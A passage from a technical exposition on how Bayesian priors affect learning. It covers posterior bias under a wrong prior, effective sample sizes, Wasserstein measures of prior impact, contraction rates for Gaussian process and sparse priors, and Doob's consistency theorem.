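The error falls to 0.05 after 700 tosses, which may be good enough for predicting the coin. But the posterior is too narrow to reflect this error. If 350 of the 700 tosses are heads, the posterior has mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.018, so the true bias is 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. Over many repetitions, the 95 per cent credible interval would contain the true bias only about 17 per cent of the time.

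A stricter criterion is that the bias be no larger than the standard error of the proportion of heads, which is 0.5/√n. This takes about 6,200 tosses. Even then, the credible interval contains the true value only about 83 per cent of the time, and reaching 94 per cent takes about 73,000 tosses.

The same calculation works for any prior that behaves like m earlier observations. Let Δ be the distance from the prior mean to the truth and σ the standard deviation of one observation. The bias is mΔ/(m + n) and the standard error is σ/√n. For a confident prior that is badly wrong, the two are equal at about

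$$n\approx\Big(\frac{m\Delta}{\sigma}\Big)^2-2m$$

For the coin, mΔ/σ is 100 × 0.4/0.5 = 80, and the formula gives 6,400 − 200 = 6,200 tosses. Reducing the bias to a fixed tolerance t takes m(Δ/t − 1) observations, which grows only in proportion to m. With a Beta(180, 20) prior, which has the same mean but counts as 200 tosses instead of 100, the bias takes 1,400 tosses instead of 700 to fall to 0.05, but about 25,200, about four times as many as before, to fall below one standard error.

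Many priors never cause this problem. If Δ is less than 2σ/√m, the bias is smaller than one standard error at every sample size. For normal data with a normal prior, σ/√m is the prior's standard deviation, so this condition holds whenever the prior mean is within two prior standard deviations of the truth.

### The total cost in log loss

When the hypotheses form a list, a Bayesian's total log loss exceeds that of someone who knows the truth by at most the logarithm of one over its prior probability. A continuous parameter has no such fixed limit. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, showed that for a model with d parameters the expected excess is (d/2) ln n plus a constant. *Asymptotic Redundancies for Universal Quantum Coding* gives their expansion in full:

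$$\frac d2\ln\frac{n}{2\pi e}+\frac12\ln\det I(\theta_0)+\ln\frac{1}{w(\theta_0)}+o(1)$$

Here I is the Fisher information matrix and o(1) is a remainder that tends to zero. Outside the remainder, the prior enters only through its density at the true parameter. Its density elsewhere affects the remainder, so that effect vanishes as the number of observations grows.

For a fair coin and a uniform prior, the expansion gives a loss of 2.7 nats after 1,000 tosses. The Beta(90, 10) prior has density $e^{-35.2}$ at 0.5, so in the long run its total loss is 35.2 nats higher than the uniform prior's. By direct calculation, about 19 of these extra nats come from the first 100 tosses and about 32 from the first 1,000. By toss 6,200, the forecast is off by 0.006 and each toss adds less than 0.0001 nats. Most of the forecast loss therefore occurs long before the prior's credible intervals become reliable.

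Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, explain where the terms come from. With n observations we can usually estimate each parameter to within about 1/√n, so all the hypotheses in a box of that width around the truth have nearly the same likelihood as the truth. The box has prior mass of about $w(\theta_0)\,n^{-d/2}$, and the logarithm of one over this mass is the prior's term, $\ln(1/w(\theta_0))$, plus (d/2) ln n. The Fisher information adjusts the size of the box, since a likelihood that curves more sharply needs a smaller one. The working rule for prior mass gives the same deficit when the radius is set to 1/√n.

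Lattimore and Hutter also extend the result to data that are dependent or change over time. Their upper bound has 2π instead of 2πe, which makes it d/2 nats larger. With one parameter, their bound on the realised loss exceeds their bound on the expected loss by at most 2.1 nats, apart from a random term that vanishes on average.

Under Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to the square root of det I, the second and third terms of the expansion add up to the same constant for every true parameter value. For a coin, the expected extra log loss over 1,000 tosses is about 3.2 nats at any bias not too close to 0 or 1. Under the uniform prior, it is 2.7 nats if the bias is 0.5 and 3.6 if it is 0.05.

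The expansion also applies to tests of a fixed hypothesis against one with an unknown parameter. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) uses it to show that evidence against a false fixed hypothesis grows by the KL divergence per observation, less a correction that includes the log prior density at the truth. Suppose a coin's true bias is 0.6 and the fixed hypothesis is that the coin is fair. Under a uniform prior on the unknown bias, the average log-likelihood ratio starts to favour the unknown-bias hypothesis after about 70 tosses. Under a Beta(90, 10) prior this takes about 1,100 tosses, even though the prior's mean of 0.9 is closer to 0.6 than to 0.5.

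The horseshoe prior, which statisticians use when they expect most parameters to be zero, has infinite density at zero. When the true value is zero, this lowers the total expected excess loss, compared with an ordinary prior, by an amount that grows only like ln ln n. The reduction is this small because the density rises only logarithmically near zero, so the prior mass within 1/√n of zero is of order (ln n)/√n. *Horseshoe Priors and MDP* (2026) instead puts the infinite density into the Clarke–Barron expansion, gets a loss of minus infinity, and concludes that the risk falls faster than any power of n. But the expansion requires a finite density, and the expected excess loss cannot be negative.

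### Counting a prior in observations

The rule for the bias depends on m, the prior's effective sample size. For a coin with a Beta(a, b) prior, m is a + b, because the posterior's parameters add up to a + b + n. For a normal mean with a normal prior, m is the variance of one observation divided by the prior variance. Both priors are conjugate, meaning the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior. Most other priors have no parameter that increases by one with each observation.

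Morita, Thall and Müller (2008), in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, proposed a way to count how many observations a prior is worth. They take a very vague prior with the same mean as the prior being measured and update it with m hypothetical observations. They then compare the curvature of the log density of this posterior, averaged over the hypothetical data, with that of the prior being measured, both at the prior mean. The effective sample size is the m that brings the two curvatures closest together. For a normal distribution this curvature is one over the variance, so the method matches the precision of the two distributions. For a Beta(3, 7) prior it gives 10, which agrees with the usual count of 3 + 7 observations.

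Morita and colleagues applied the method to Thall and Lee's 2003 model for finding a tolerable drug dose. Thall and Lee had chosen normal priors with standard deviation 2 for the average toxicity and for the effect of dose. Together these priors counted as 2.3 patients, so the data would outweigh them after three patients. With a standard deviation of 0.5, they would have counted as 37.

Other definitions also agree on the standard cases but can differ greatly elsewhere, as *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) points out. One of its examples has normal data with variance 100 and a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom and scale 1. This prior resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails. Dividing the observation variance by the prior variance gives an effective sample size of 33, while Morita and colleagues' method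 gives 133 because it depends only on the prior's sharp central peak.

Neuenschwander and colleagues therefore add a requirement. If someone plans to collect N observations, the expected effective sample size of the posterior should be that of the prior plus N. Morita and colleagues' method fails this test: after 100 observations the expected total exceeds 100 by only 83, not 133. The definition Neuenschwander and colleagues propose averages over the whole prior:

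$$\text{ESS}=E_\theta\left[\frac{-\,\frac{d^2}{d\theta^2}\ln w(\theta)}{I(\theta)}\right]$$

The numerator is the prior's curvature at θ and the denominator is the information in one observation. Updating the prior on N observations adds the data's curvature to the numerator. On average, this curvature is N times the denominator, so the expected ratio rises by exactly N. In the Student-t example, this definition gives 67 before and after the data.

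The choice of definition matters in clinical trials that use old data to reduce the number of new patients needed. Neuenschwander and colleagues discuss a trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease. The investigators gave the drug to 24 patients and a placebo to only six, because eight earlier trials had measured the response to placebo in 513 patients.

Response rates in those trials ranged from 12 to 37 per cent, so the placebo rate in a new trial was quite uncertain. The prior built from them has a mean of 26 per cent and a 95 per cent interval from 11 to 46 per cent. By Neuenschwander and colleagues' definition, it is equivalent to 36 or 38 patients, depending on how closely a mixture of Beta distributions approximates it. Morita and colleagues' method gives 57 and 91 for the same two approximations, although they are almost identical in shape.

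Because the trials differ, the 513 earlier patients count as fewer than 40 new ones. The prior still has about six times the weight of the six new placebo patients. If it behaved like a Beta distribution worth 36 patients and the true placebo rate in the new trial were 46 per cent, the estimate would average only about 29 per cent, making the drug look better than it is.

### Priors that subtract observations

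All these definitions measure how concentrated a prior is, regardless of whether it is concentrated near the true value. The Beta(90, 10) prior would count as 100 tosses of information even though it makes the estimate worse. Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2021), in *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior-likelihood discordance*, allow the effective sample size to be negative. They compare the prior with a baseline, usually a flat prior, and measure the accuracy of each posterior by its variance plus the squared error of its mean, averaged over possible data. The prior is worth M observations if the posterior from n observations and the actual prior is as accurate as the posterior from n + M observations and the baseline.

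For normal data with a normal prior the answer is exact. Let r = m/n, and let z = √m Δ/σ be the number of prior standard deviations between the prior mean and the truth. Then

$$M=m\left[1-\frac{(1+r)(z^2-1)}{2(1+r)+r(z^2-1)}\right]$$

The prior is worth its nominal m observations when z² is 1, because an estimate from m real observations would typically miss the truth by about one standard error. A prior centred exactly on the truth is more accurate than that, and counts as between 1.5m and 2m observations. As z² rises above 1, the prior is worth less than m observations, and once z² passes 3 + 2r, the prior does harm. With plenty of data, this happens when the prior mean is about 1.7 prior standard deviations from the truth.

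Reimherr and colleagues show that the formula holds approximately for many other models. For the fair coin and the Beta(90, 10) prior, with σ = 0.5, z is 8:

| Tosses | Bias of the posterior mean | Bias in standard errors | Value of the prior in tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 4.0 | −88 |
| 700 | 0.050 | 2.6 | −538 |
| 6,200 | 0.006 | 1.0 | −2,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.0004 | 0.25 | −2,950 |

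After 700 tosses, the posterior is only as accurate as one from 162 tosses and a flat prior. The loss grows with the sample size n toward a limit, where M is m(3 − z²)/2, or −3,050 in this example. When a confident prior is badly wrong, this long-run loss is roughly ½(mΔ/σ)² observations, about half the number needed for the bias to fall below one standard error. Losing 3,050 tosses is serious in a study of 5,000 but hardly matters in a study of a million.

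In practice nobody knows the truth, so Reimherr and colleagues estimate these quantities from the data, either with the formula or by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the data set. They applied the second method to 55 patients, 18 of whom had a form of lupus nephritis, and a prior that other statisticians recommended as weakly informative. The prior was worth between two and six patients, at most about a tenth of what the data provided.

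Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2021), in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, object that averaging over possible data sets does not show how the prior affected the analysis of the observed data. They keep the observed data fixed and ask how many further observations someone with the baseline prior would need to reach a similar posterior. They use the actual posterior to predict these further observations and measure similarity by Wasserstein distance. Their example has 20 observations and a normal prior with a nominal size of 10. If the sample mean is close to the prior mean, the prior counts as about 10.5 observations. If the two means differ by 0.6, nearly two prior standard deviations, it counts as about 14.5.

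So when the prior conflicts with the data, this measure goes up and Reimherr and colleagues' measure goes down. Suppose the coin has landed heads 350 times in 700 tosses and, for simplicity, that future tosses land heads exactly 55 per cent of the time, the posterior mean under the Beta(90, 10) prior. Someone with a flat prior would need about 5,100 more of these tosses to get as close as possible to the Beta(90, 10) user's posterior. By Reimherr and colleagues' measure, the Beta(90, 10) prior is worth −538 tosses. The first figure measures the prior's influence, which a reader needs to know to judge whether an analysis depends on its prior. The second measures how much the prior helps or harms, so it shows how many observations are lost to a poor prior.

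### Distances between posteriors

Effective sample sizes translate a prior's influence into observations. We can also measure it in the units of the parameter, as the Wasserstein distance between the posterior and the one a flat prior would have given. Ley, Reinert and Swan (2015), in *Distances between nested densities and a measure of the impact*, derived bounds on this distance, using the version based on average distance instead of squared distance. For n normal observations with known variance σ² and any smooth enough prior, the distance W satisfies

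$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\Big|E\Big[\frac{d}{d\theta}\ln w(\theta)\Big]\Big|\;\le\;W\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,E\Big[\Big|\frac{d}{d\theta}\ln w(\theta)\Big|\Big]$$

where the averages are over the posterior. This is the earlier formula for the shift, now with guarantees at every sample size. The two bounds agree when the prior density only rises, or only falls, over the region where the posterior lies, which is usual when the prior is centred far from the data.

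For a normal prior with mean μ and variance δ², the lower bound is σ²|x̄ − μ|/(nδ² + σ²), where x̄ is the sample mean. The upper bound adds a term that shrinks like $n^{-3/2}$. Both bounds therefore grow linearly with the gap between the prior mean and the sample mean, which measures the conflict between the prior and the data.

Ghaderinezhad and Ley (2018), in *A general measure of the impact of priors in Bayesian statistics*, extend the bounds to any two priors, provided the range of one posterior contains that of the other. The lower bound is the difference between the two posterior means, and the distance between the posteriors equals this bound if the ratio of the prior densities only rises or only falls. In their normal, binomial and Poisson examples, both bounds are of order 1/n.

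In one example, they compare a Beta prior with the Haldane prior, whose density is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)) and which makes the posterior mean equal to the proportion of heads. For a Beta(90, 10) prior and 350 heads in 700 tosses, their lower and upper bounds on the distance between the posteriors are 0.050 and 0.066. The true distance is almost exactly 0.05, because the ratio of the Beta prior to the Haldane prior increases until θ = 0.9, and both posteriors are concentrated well below that.

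These formulas cover one parameter at a time and require posteriors simple enough to work with by hand. In *The Wasserstein Impact Measure (WIM)*, Ghaderinezhad, Ley and Serrien (2020) compute the distance numerically instead. For one parameter, it is the area between the two posteriors' cumulative distribution functions. For several parameters, they estimate the distance from samples drawn from both posteriors. The numerical approach also removes the condition on the posteriors' ranges, but its result applies only to the data set at hand and gives no formula for how the prior's influence will shrink with more data.

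### Heavy tails and prior-data conflict

Ley and colleagues' bound also shows why a prior's tails matter so much when the prior is wrong. Suppose the true mean is 10, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the prior is standard normal. The slope of the log prior density is −θ, so the pull towards zero grows in proportion to the distance from zero. The prior has the weight of only one observation, but the posterior mean's bias is 10/(n + 1) towards zero, which falls below one standard error only after about 98 observations. If the true mean were 100, this would take about 10,000 observations.

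The Cauchy distribution has a similar hump in the middle but much heavier tails, with a density proportional to 1/(1 + θ²). The slope of its log density is −2θ/(1 + θ²), so the pull is strongest at a distance of 1 and falls to about 0.2 at a distance of 10 and 0.02 at 100. With a true mean of 10, a single observation is typically enough, since the bias is then about 0.2 and the standard error is 1. The slope is never steeper than 1, so by Ley and colleagues' upper bound a standard Cauchy prior moves the posterior by at most 1/n, whatever the data.

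Heavy tails help even more when the prior is confident. Suppose the true mean is 1 and a normal prior centred at 0 counts as 100 observations, so its standard deviation is 0.1. By the rule for the bias, overcoming this prior takes about 9,800 observations. Overcoming a Cauchy prior with scale 0.1 takes about a dozen if the sample mean equals the true mean. For the first few observations, the posterior can have two humps, one near the prior's centre and one near the data. The estimate moves quickly once the data rule out the first hump.

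A heavy-tailed prior offers this protection but contributes less information when it is right. Under Neuenschwander and colleagues' formula, a Student-t prior with ν degrees of freedom counts as (ν + 1)/(ν + 3) times as many observations as a normal prior of the same scale. A Cauchy prior (ν = 1) therefore counts as half as many. That loss is small compared with thousands of observations, but a heavy-tailed prior also has little influence when it conflicts with the data, even if the data are wrong. If the true mean is near 0 and someone mistakenly records a single observation as 10, the normal prior leads to an estimate of 5 and the Cauchy prior to one of about 9.8.

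## Infinite-dimensional models: how the prior limits the rate of learning

When a model has only a few parameters, the prior's effect soon becomes small compared with the posterior's width. The effect lasts much longer when the unknown is a whole curve, such as a probability density or the response to a drug at every dose. A finite data set determines only the broad shape of a curve, and the finer detail comes from the prior. More data determine more of the detail, but never all of it. The prior therefore affects the contraction rate itself, and the ratio of observations needed with a poor prior to those needed with a good one grows with the accuracy we want.

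### Why no prior is uniform over curves

We can write a curve on an interval as a sum of waves of increasing frequency. The sizes of the waves are the curve's coefficients θ₁, θ₂, and so on. The distance between two curves is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients.

A uniform prior would give the same probability to every ball of a given radius. The ball of radius 1 around the zero curve contains infinitely many separate balls of radius 1/4, one centred on each curve that has a single coefficient equal to 1/2 and the rest zero. These balls have equal probabilities that add up to at most 1, so each probability is zero. But countably many balls of this radius cover the whole space, which would then have probability zero instead of 1. The argument fails for a coin's bias because an interval has room for only finitely many separate pieces of a given length.

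Independent standard normal priors on all the coefficients don't work either. The squared coefficients would have an infinite sum, so this prior is not a proper distribution on the space of curves, as Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011) note in *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*. The prior variances must have a finite sum, so they have to shrink as the frequency rises. Choosing how fast they shrink means making an assumption about how smooth the curve is.

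Castillo's prior gives the ith coefficient of a curve a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $i^{-1-2\alpha}$. The true curve, with coefficients $\theta_i$, has smoothness β if the sum of $i^{2\beta}\theta_i^2$ is finite, which for a whole number β means roughly that it has β derivatives. Curves drawn from the prior have every smoothness below α, but not α itself. So even when α = β, the prior and posterior both give probability zero to the set of curves as smooth as the truth, an observation Castillo repeats from earlier work. This does no harm, because the posterior can still concentrate on curves very close to the truth.

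### The concentration function

These random curves are an example of a Gaussian process, a random curve whose heights at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. To find the contraction rate for such a prior, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008), in *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors*, define the concentration function. For a true curve $f_0$ and a random curve W from the prior, it is

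$$\varphi(\varepsilon)=\inf_{h:\,\|h-f_0\|<\varepsilon}\|h\|_{\mathbb H}^2\;-\;\ln\Pr(\|W\|<\varepsilon)$$

The last term, the small-ball exponent, is the negative natural logarithm of the prior probability of the ε-ball around the zero curve. It doesn't depend on the true curve.

The other term is the approximation cost, the price of moving the ball from the zero curve to the truth. A normal density with standard deviation σ is lower at h than at 0 by a factor of $e^{-h^2/2\sigma^2}$. For a whole curve these factors multiply, so the exponents add. The norm in the formula is this sum without the factor of one half:

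$$\|h\|_{\mathbb H}^2=\sum_i i^{1+2\alpha}\,h_i^2$$

The norm can be infinite for the true curve, so the formula uses the smallest norm among curves within ε of the truth. The curves with a finite norm form the prior's reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

The prior mass within ε of the truth lies between $e^{-\varphi(\varepsilon/2)}$ and $e^{-\varphi(\varepsilon)}$. The concentration function is therefore close to the deficit in the working rule, and van der Vaart and van Zanten obtain the rate by solving

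$$\varphi(\varepsilon)\le n\varepsilon^2$$

They prove that this inequality implies, up to constants, all three conditions of Ghosal and colleagues' general theorem. The result covers density estimation, regression and classification, provided the distance between curves matches the statistical distance between the distributions those curves describe.

### Solving for the rate

Suppose each observation is a coefficient plus independent normal noise of variance 1/n, a standard idealisation of n noisy measurements of a curve. Castillo bounds the approximation cost by keeping only the first K waves of the truth. The waves left out have total size at most a constant times $K^{-\beta}$, so a K of about $\varepsilon^{-1/\beta}$ is enough to bring that size down to about $\varepsilon$. The norm of the curve formed by the first K waves then gives an approximation cost of at most about $\varepsilon^{-(1+2\alpha-2\beta)/\beta}$,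 or a constant if $2\beta > 1+2\alpha$. The small-ball cost is about $\varepsilon^{-1/\alpha}$.

Setting the small-ball cost equal to nε² gives $\varepsilon=n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$, and setting the approximation cost equal to nε² gives $\varepsilon=n^{-\beta/(2\alpha+1)}$. The slower of the two determines the rate:

$$\varepsilon_n=n^{-\min(\alpha,\beta)/(2\alpha+1)}$$

The best rate that any method can guarantee for curves of smoothness β is $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+1)}$, and the prior reaches it only if α = β. The table shows the effect of a mismatch when β = 2, ignoring all constants.

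| Prior smoothness α | Small-ball cost at error 0.1 | Approximation cost at error 0.1 | Observations for 0.1 | Observations for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (too rough) | 100 nats | 1 nat | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 2 (matched) | 3.2 nats | 3.2 nats | 316 | 100,000 |
| 5 (too smooth) | 1.6 nats | 3,160 nats | 316,000 | 100 billion |

The posterior mean shows where the losses come from. It multiplies the measured value of the ith coefficient by $n/(n+i^{2\alpha+1})$. Estimates of coefficients with i well below $n^{1/(2\alpha+1)}$ therefore depend almost entirely on the data, while the prior shrinks those well above it to nearly zero. With α = 1/2 and 10,000 observations, the cut-off is 100 waves. About three waves would be enough for an error of 0.1, and the rest add mostly noise. With α = 5, moving the cut-off to three waves takes 316,000 observations.

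Constant factors matter a great deal here because, for the too-smooth prior, the number of observations grows like $\varepsilon^{-5.5}$, so a factor of two in the error changes it 45-fold. For a particular curve, we can calculate the posterior directly. We use the curve whose $i$th coefficient is $i^{-5/2}$, which has every smoothness below 2, and define the error as the root-mean-square distance between the truth and a random curve from the posterior.

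| Prior smoothness α | Observations for error 0.1 | Observations for error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 55,000 | 555 million |
| 2 | 690 | 246,000 |
| 5 | 3,900 | 1.2 billion |

The formula overstates how many extra observations the too-smooth prior needs by a factor of about 80, but it predicts well how that number grows as the error shrinks. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 300,000 times as many observations under that prior and about 360 times as many under the matched one. The too-smooth prior needs six times as many observations as the matched prior at an error of 0.1, and nearly 5,000 times as many at 0.01.

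The most common Gaussian process priors have the same problem. Brownian motion, the path of a continuous random walk, has smoothness 1/2. Van der Vaart and van Zanten turn it into a prior on densities by exponentiating the path and rescaling it to have total probability 1. The posterior then concentrates at the rate $n^{-1/4}$ for every true density whose logarithm has smoothness of at least 1/2, and extra smoothness doesn't improve the rate. Integrating the path k times raises the prior's smoothness to k + 1/2, which speeds up concentration if the true density is smooth but slows it if the density is rough.

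The squared-exponential process is at the other extreme, with random curves that are infinitely differentiable. *Bayesian Regularization* (van der Vaart, 2010) gives its rate as nearly 1/√n when the true curve is extremely smooth, but only a power of 1/ln n when the true curve has finite smoothness. If that power is 1, halving the error requires squaring the sample size, for example from a thousand observations to a million.

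### Lower bounds

These rates are only upper bounds on the error, but Castillo proves lower bounds that confirm the losses are real. If α ≤ β, nearly all the posterior probability lies at least a distance of order $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$ from the truth. This holds for every truth of smoothness β, even a flat line at zero, because the small-ball probability is the same for all of them. For the Brownian prior on densities, he also proves that the posterior stays at least a multiple of $n^{-1/4}$ from any smooth enough truth, measured by the largest gap between the two densities.

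The result for a prior that is too smooth is weaker. Castillo constructs a true curve of smoothness β for which the rate can improve on $n^{-\beta/(2\alpha+1)}$ by at most a power of ln n. Other curves in the same smoothness class may be much easier to learn. If the true curve were a single wave of the lowest frequency, the approximation term would stay bounded, and the prior with α = 5 would reach an error of 0.1 after about 160 observations, again ignoring constants. How much too smooth a prior slows learning therefore depends on the curve, while too rough a prior is slow for every curve in the class.

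### Credible sets that miss the truth

A posterior that concentrates slowly can also be too narrow to reflect its error, which makes it more harmful. Knapik and colleagues study credible balls, which are centred on the posterior mean and hold, say, 95 per cent of the posterior probability. If α is greater than β, then for some true curves the probability that the ball contains the truth tends to zero. This happens because the bias of the posterior mean is of order $n^{-\beta/(2\alpha+1)}$, while the posterior's width is of the smaller order $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$.

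For the curve with coefficients $i^{-5/2}$, the prior with α = 5 gives a 95 per cent credible ball of radius 0.036 after 3,900 observations. The posterior mean is about 0.098 from the true curve. Nearly all of this distance is bias, which is the same in every data set, so the ball almost never contains the true curve.

A prior that is too rough instead makes the ball too large. With α = 1/2 and 55,000 observations, the ball has radius 0.085 and the posterior mean is about 0.058 from the truth, so the ball contains the truth practically every time. In general, the coverage tends to 1 when α is below β, and the ball is too large only by a constant factor. Knapik and colleagues therefore suggest a prior slightly rougher than the truth, which slows concentration a little but gives a reasonable idea of the remaining uncertainty. When α = β, the coverage tends to 1 for any fixed curve, but at each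 sample size there may be other curves of the same smoothness with much lower coverage.

An earlier paper concluded that credible balls almost never contain the truth when the truth is a random draw from the prior. Knapik and colleagues argue that this applies only when the prior is smoother than the truth. That fits the definitions above, since a random draw from the prior is always slightly rougher than α.

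Some features of a curve are easier to learn than the whole curve. Its average height over an interval depends mostly on the low-frequency waves, which the data soon determine. Knapik and colleagues' results imply that the posterior for such an average narrows like 1/√n whenever α is below β, and that its credible intervals have the right coverage for large n. The height at a single point is harder to learn, and the best prior for it has α = β − 1/2, instead of the α = β that is best for the whole curve.

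Learning is slower under every prior when the data are indirect. In one of Knapik and colleagues' examples, we observe only the running total of a curve, with noise. The denominator in the rate's exponent rises from 2α + 1 to 2α + 3, so with α = β = 2, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 3,160 observations instead of 316.

### Learning the smoothness from the data

Rescaling a prior can correct a mismatch between its smoothness α and the truth's smoothness β. If we multiply every random curve by a factor τ that depends on n, a smooth prior can reach the best rate for any rougher truth. A rough prior can do so only for truths of smoothness up to 2α + 1. For α = 1/2 that limit is 2, and τ = $n^{-0.3}$ reduces the 10,000 observations in the first table to 316. But the right τ depends on β, which is unknown in advance.

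The Bayesian solution is to put a prior on the smoothness or the scale. Suppose the prior is a mixture that gives weight λ to the right value of α. Its mass near the truth is then at least λ times the mass under the matched prior, so the deficit rises by at most ln(1/λ). A weight of one in ten adds at most 2.3 nats. Because the matched prior's deficit grows without limit as ε shrinks, this increase eventually becomes negligible. Van der Vaart's version of the theorem also has to control the rougher priors in the mixture, which could otherwise fit noise, but it allows many choices of weights. The posterior then gives almost no probability to values of α that are too small.

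Stretching or shrinking the random curves horizontally also changes their smoothness. *Adaptive Bayesian estimation using a Gaussian random field with inverse Gamma bandwidth* (2009) takes a very smooth process and puts an inverse Gamma prior on how far to stretch it. This single prior suits every level of smoothness.

Dolmeta and Giordano (2025), in *A nonparametric Bayesian analysis of independent and identically distributed observations*, extend the idea to events whose frequency depends on several conditions, such as wildfires that depend on the weather. The frequency of fires may change sharply with one weather variable and slowly with another, so they stretch each variable by its own amount and put a prior on these amounts. The posterior adapts to a different smoothness in each direction. It concentrates at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the statistical behaviour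 of the conditions is the same everywhere in the region.

The main drawback of adaptation is that it can make credible sets unreliable. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, choose the α that maximises the marginal likelihood and use the posterior for that α. This posterior contracts at nearly the best rate even when β is unknown, but for some true curves its credible balls do not reliably contain the truth.

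The curves that Szabó and colleagues construct have long runs of coefficients equal to zero, followed by coefficients of ordinary size. At some sample sizes, the noise hides everything after one of these runs. The visible part then looks like a much smoother curve, so the method chooses too large an α and the ball is too small. The coverage tends to zero along a sequence of such sample sizes. No other method can fully avoid the problem, because a confidence set can't both guarantee coverage at every level of smoothness and be as small as each level allows.

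The guarantee returns for curves whose visible part is a fair guide to the rest. Szabó and colleagues call them "polished tail" curves and require, for all N above some fixed number,

$$\sum_{i\ge N}\theta_i^2\;\le\;L_0\sum_{i=N}^{\rho N}\theta_i^2$$

for constants L₀ and ρ. The curve with coefficients $i^{-5/2}$ passes easily: with ρ = 2, about fifteen sixteenths of the sum beyond any large N comes from the waves between N and 2N. For curves like this, the credible ball has good coverage once we enlarge it by a constant factor. The troublesome curves are improbable under every prior in the family, but the data can't show whether the true curve is one of them.

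### Sparse means and heavy tails

A prior can also assume sparsity instead of smoothness. In *Needles and Straw in a Haystack*, Castillo and van der Vaart (2012) consider n unknown means, most of them exactly zero, each observed once with noise of variance 1. Each increase in n adds as many unknown means as observations, so there is still only one observation per mean.

The prior first picks the number of nonzero means, then which ones they are, and then their values. Suppose p of the n means are nonzero. If we knew which ones, the total squared error would be of order p. Not knowing raises the best possible order to p ln(n/p). With 25 nonzero means out of 500, p ln(n/p) is about 75, while using the raw observations as estimates gives an expected total squared error of 500.

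The prior on the number of nonzero means has to fall at least exponentially, so that the posterior doesn't include too many, but it mustn't fall too fast. Castillo and van der Vaart show that when p of the n means are nonzero, the squared error is at most of the order of p ln(n/p) or the deficit, the log of one over the prior probability of p, whichever is larger. At p = 25, p ln(n/p) is about 75 nats. A prior that roughly halves with each extra nonzero mean has a deficit of about 18 nats, so it doesn't weaken the bound. One proportional to $e^{-p^2}$ has a deficit of more than 600 nats, which makes the bound about eight times larger.

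The prior on the nonzero values needs heavy enough tails, for the same reason as in models with few parameters. Under a standard normal prior, the posterior centre for each nonzero mean is only half the observed value. If the 25 nonzero means all equal 10, this bias alone adds 625 to the squared error, even if we know which means are nonzero, and this is worse than using the raw observations. Under a Laplace prior, with density proportional to $e^{-|\theta|}$, the slope of the log density is never steeper than 1, so the bias adds at most about 25 however large the means are.

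*Needles and Straw in a Haystack* proves that the normal prior fails in this way whenever the sum of the squared means is much larger than p ln(n/p). The posterior probability of a ball around the truth then tends to zero, even if the radius is a small fixed fraction of the truth's distance from zero. When the means are smaller, the normal prior does well, but so does estimating every mean as zero. A wider normal prior only raises the size of the means at which it starts to fail. In simulations with 500 means, 25 of them equal to 5, a Laplace prior combined with a slowly falling prior on the number of nonzero means gave posterior medians with an average squared error of 68.

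*Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* applies a different kind of sparsity to probability distributions in many dimensions, where smoothness helps very little. For twice-differentiable densities with an effective dimension of 19, an optimistic estimate for a large collection of photographs, the best guaranteed error falls like $n^{-2/23}$. Reducing the error tenfold then takes more than 100 billion times as much data.

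The 2026 paper instead considers priors that concentrate on well-separated clusters of distributions and don't give equal weight to every small, smooth change in a density. If k measures this concentration, the average error after n observations is of order √(k/n), up to logarithms, so cutting the error tenfold takes only about 100 times as much data. But the result assumes that the prior is known exactly and averages over truths drawn from it. A truth in a region with little prior probability could take far longer to learn and would hardly change the average.

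## Priors that lead to false conclusions however many data arrive

A prior of the wrong smoothness slows learning about a curve, but the posterior still converges to the truth. Under some other priors, the posterior concentrates on a false hypothesis or keeps moving between several, however many data arrive. In 1949, the mathematician Joseph Doob published a theorem that confines such failures to a set of possible truths with prior probability zero. How much this guarantees depends on which truths the set contains.

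### Doob's theorem

Doob only sketched the argument, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete proof. The theorem requires that the observations be independent draws from a single distribution and that different parameter values give different distributions. The other conditions are technical. The prior doesn't have to meet the KL condition, and nobody has to construct a test.

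The proof assumes that the true θ is drawn from the prior and that the data are then generated from θ. For a coin, let B be an interval of possible biases. The posterior probability of B is the expected value, given the tosses so far, of a quantity that equals 1 if θ is in B and 0 if it isn't. This probability is a martingale as the tosses accumulate, meaning that its next value is on average equal to its current one. The posterior mean is also a martingale. Under a uniform prior, it is 7/12 after 6 heads in 10 tosses. Another head would raise it to 8/13 and a tail would lower it to 7/13, and the average of these, weighted by 7/12 and 5/12, is 7/12 again. A bounded martingale converges with probability one, so the posterior probability of B does too.

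As tosses accumulate, the posterior probability that θ is in an interval B converges to its probability given the whole infinite sequence. The proportion of heads converges to θ, so the infinite sequence determines θ, and the limit is 1 if θ is in B and 0 otherwise. Applying this to every interval with rational endpoints covers all the neighbourhoods of θ, so the posterior concentrates at θ. The exceptions have probability zero when θ is drawn from the prior, so concentration can fail only for a set of values of θ with prior probability zero.

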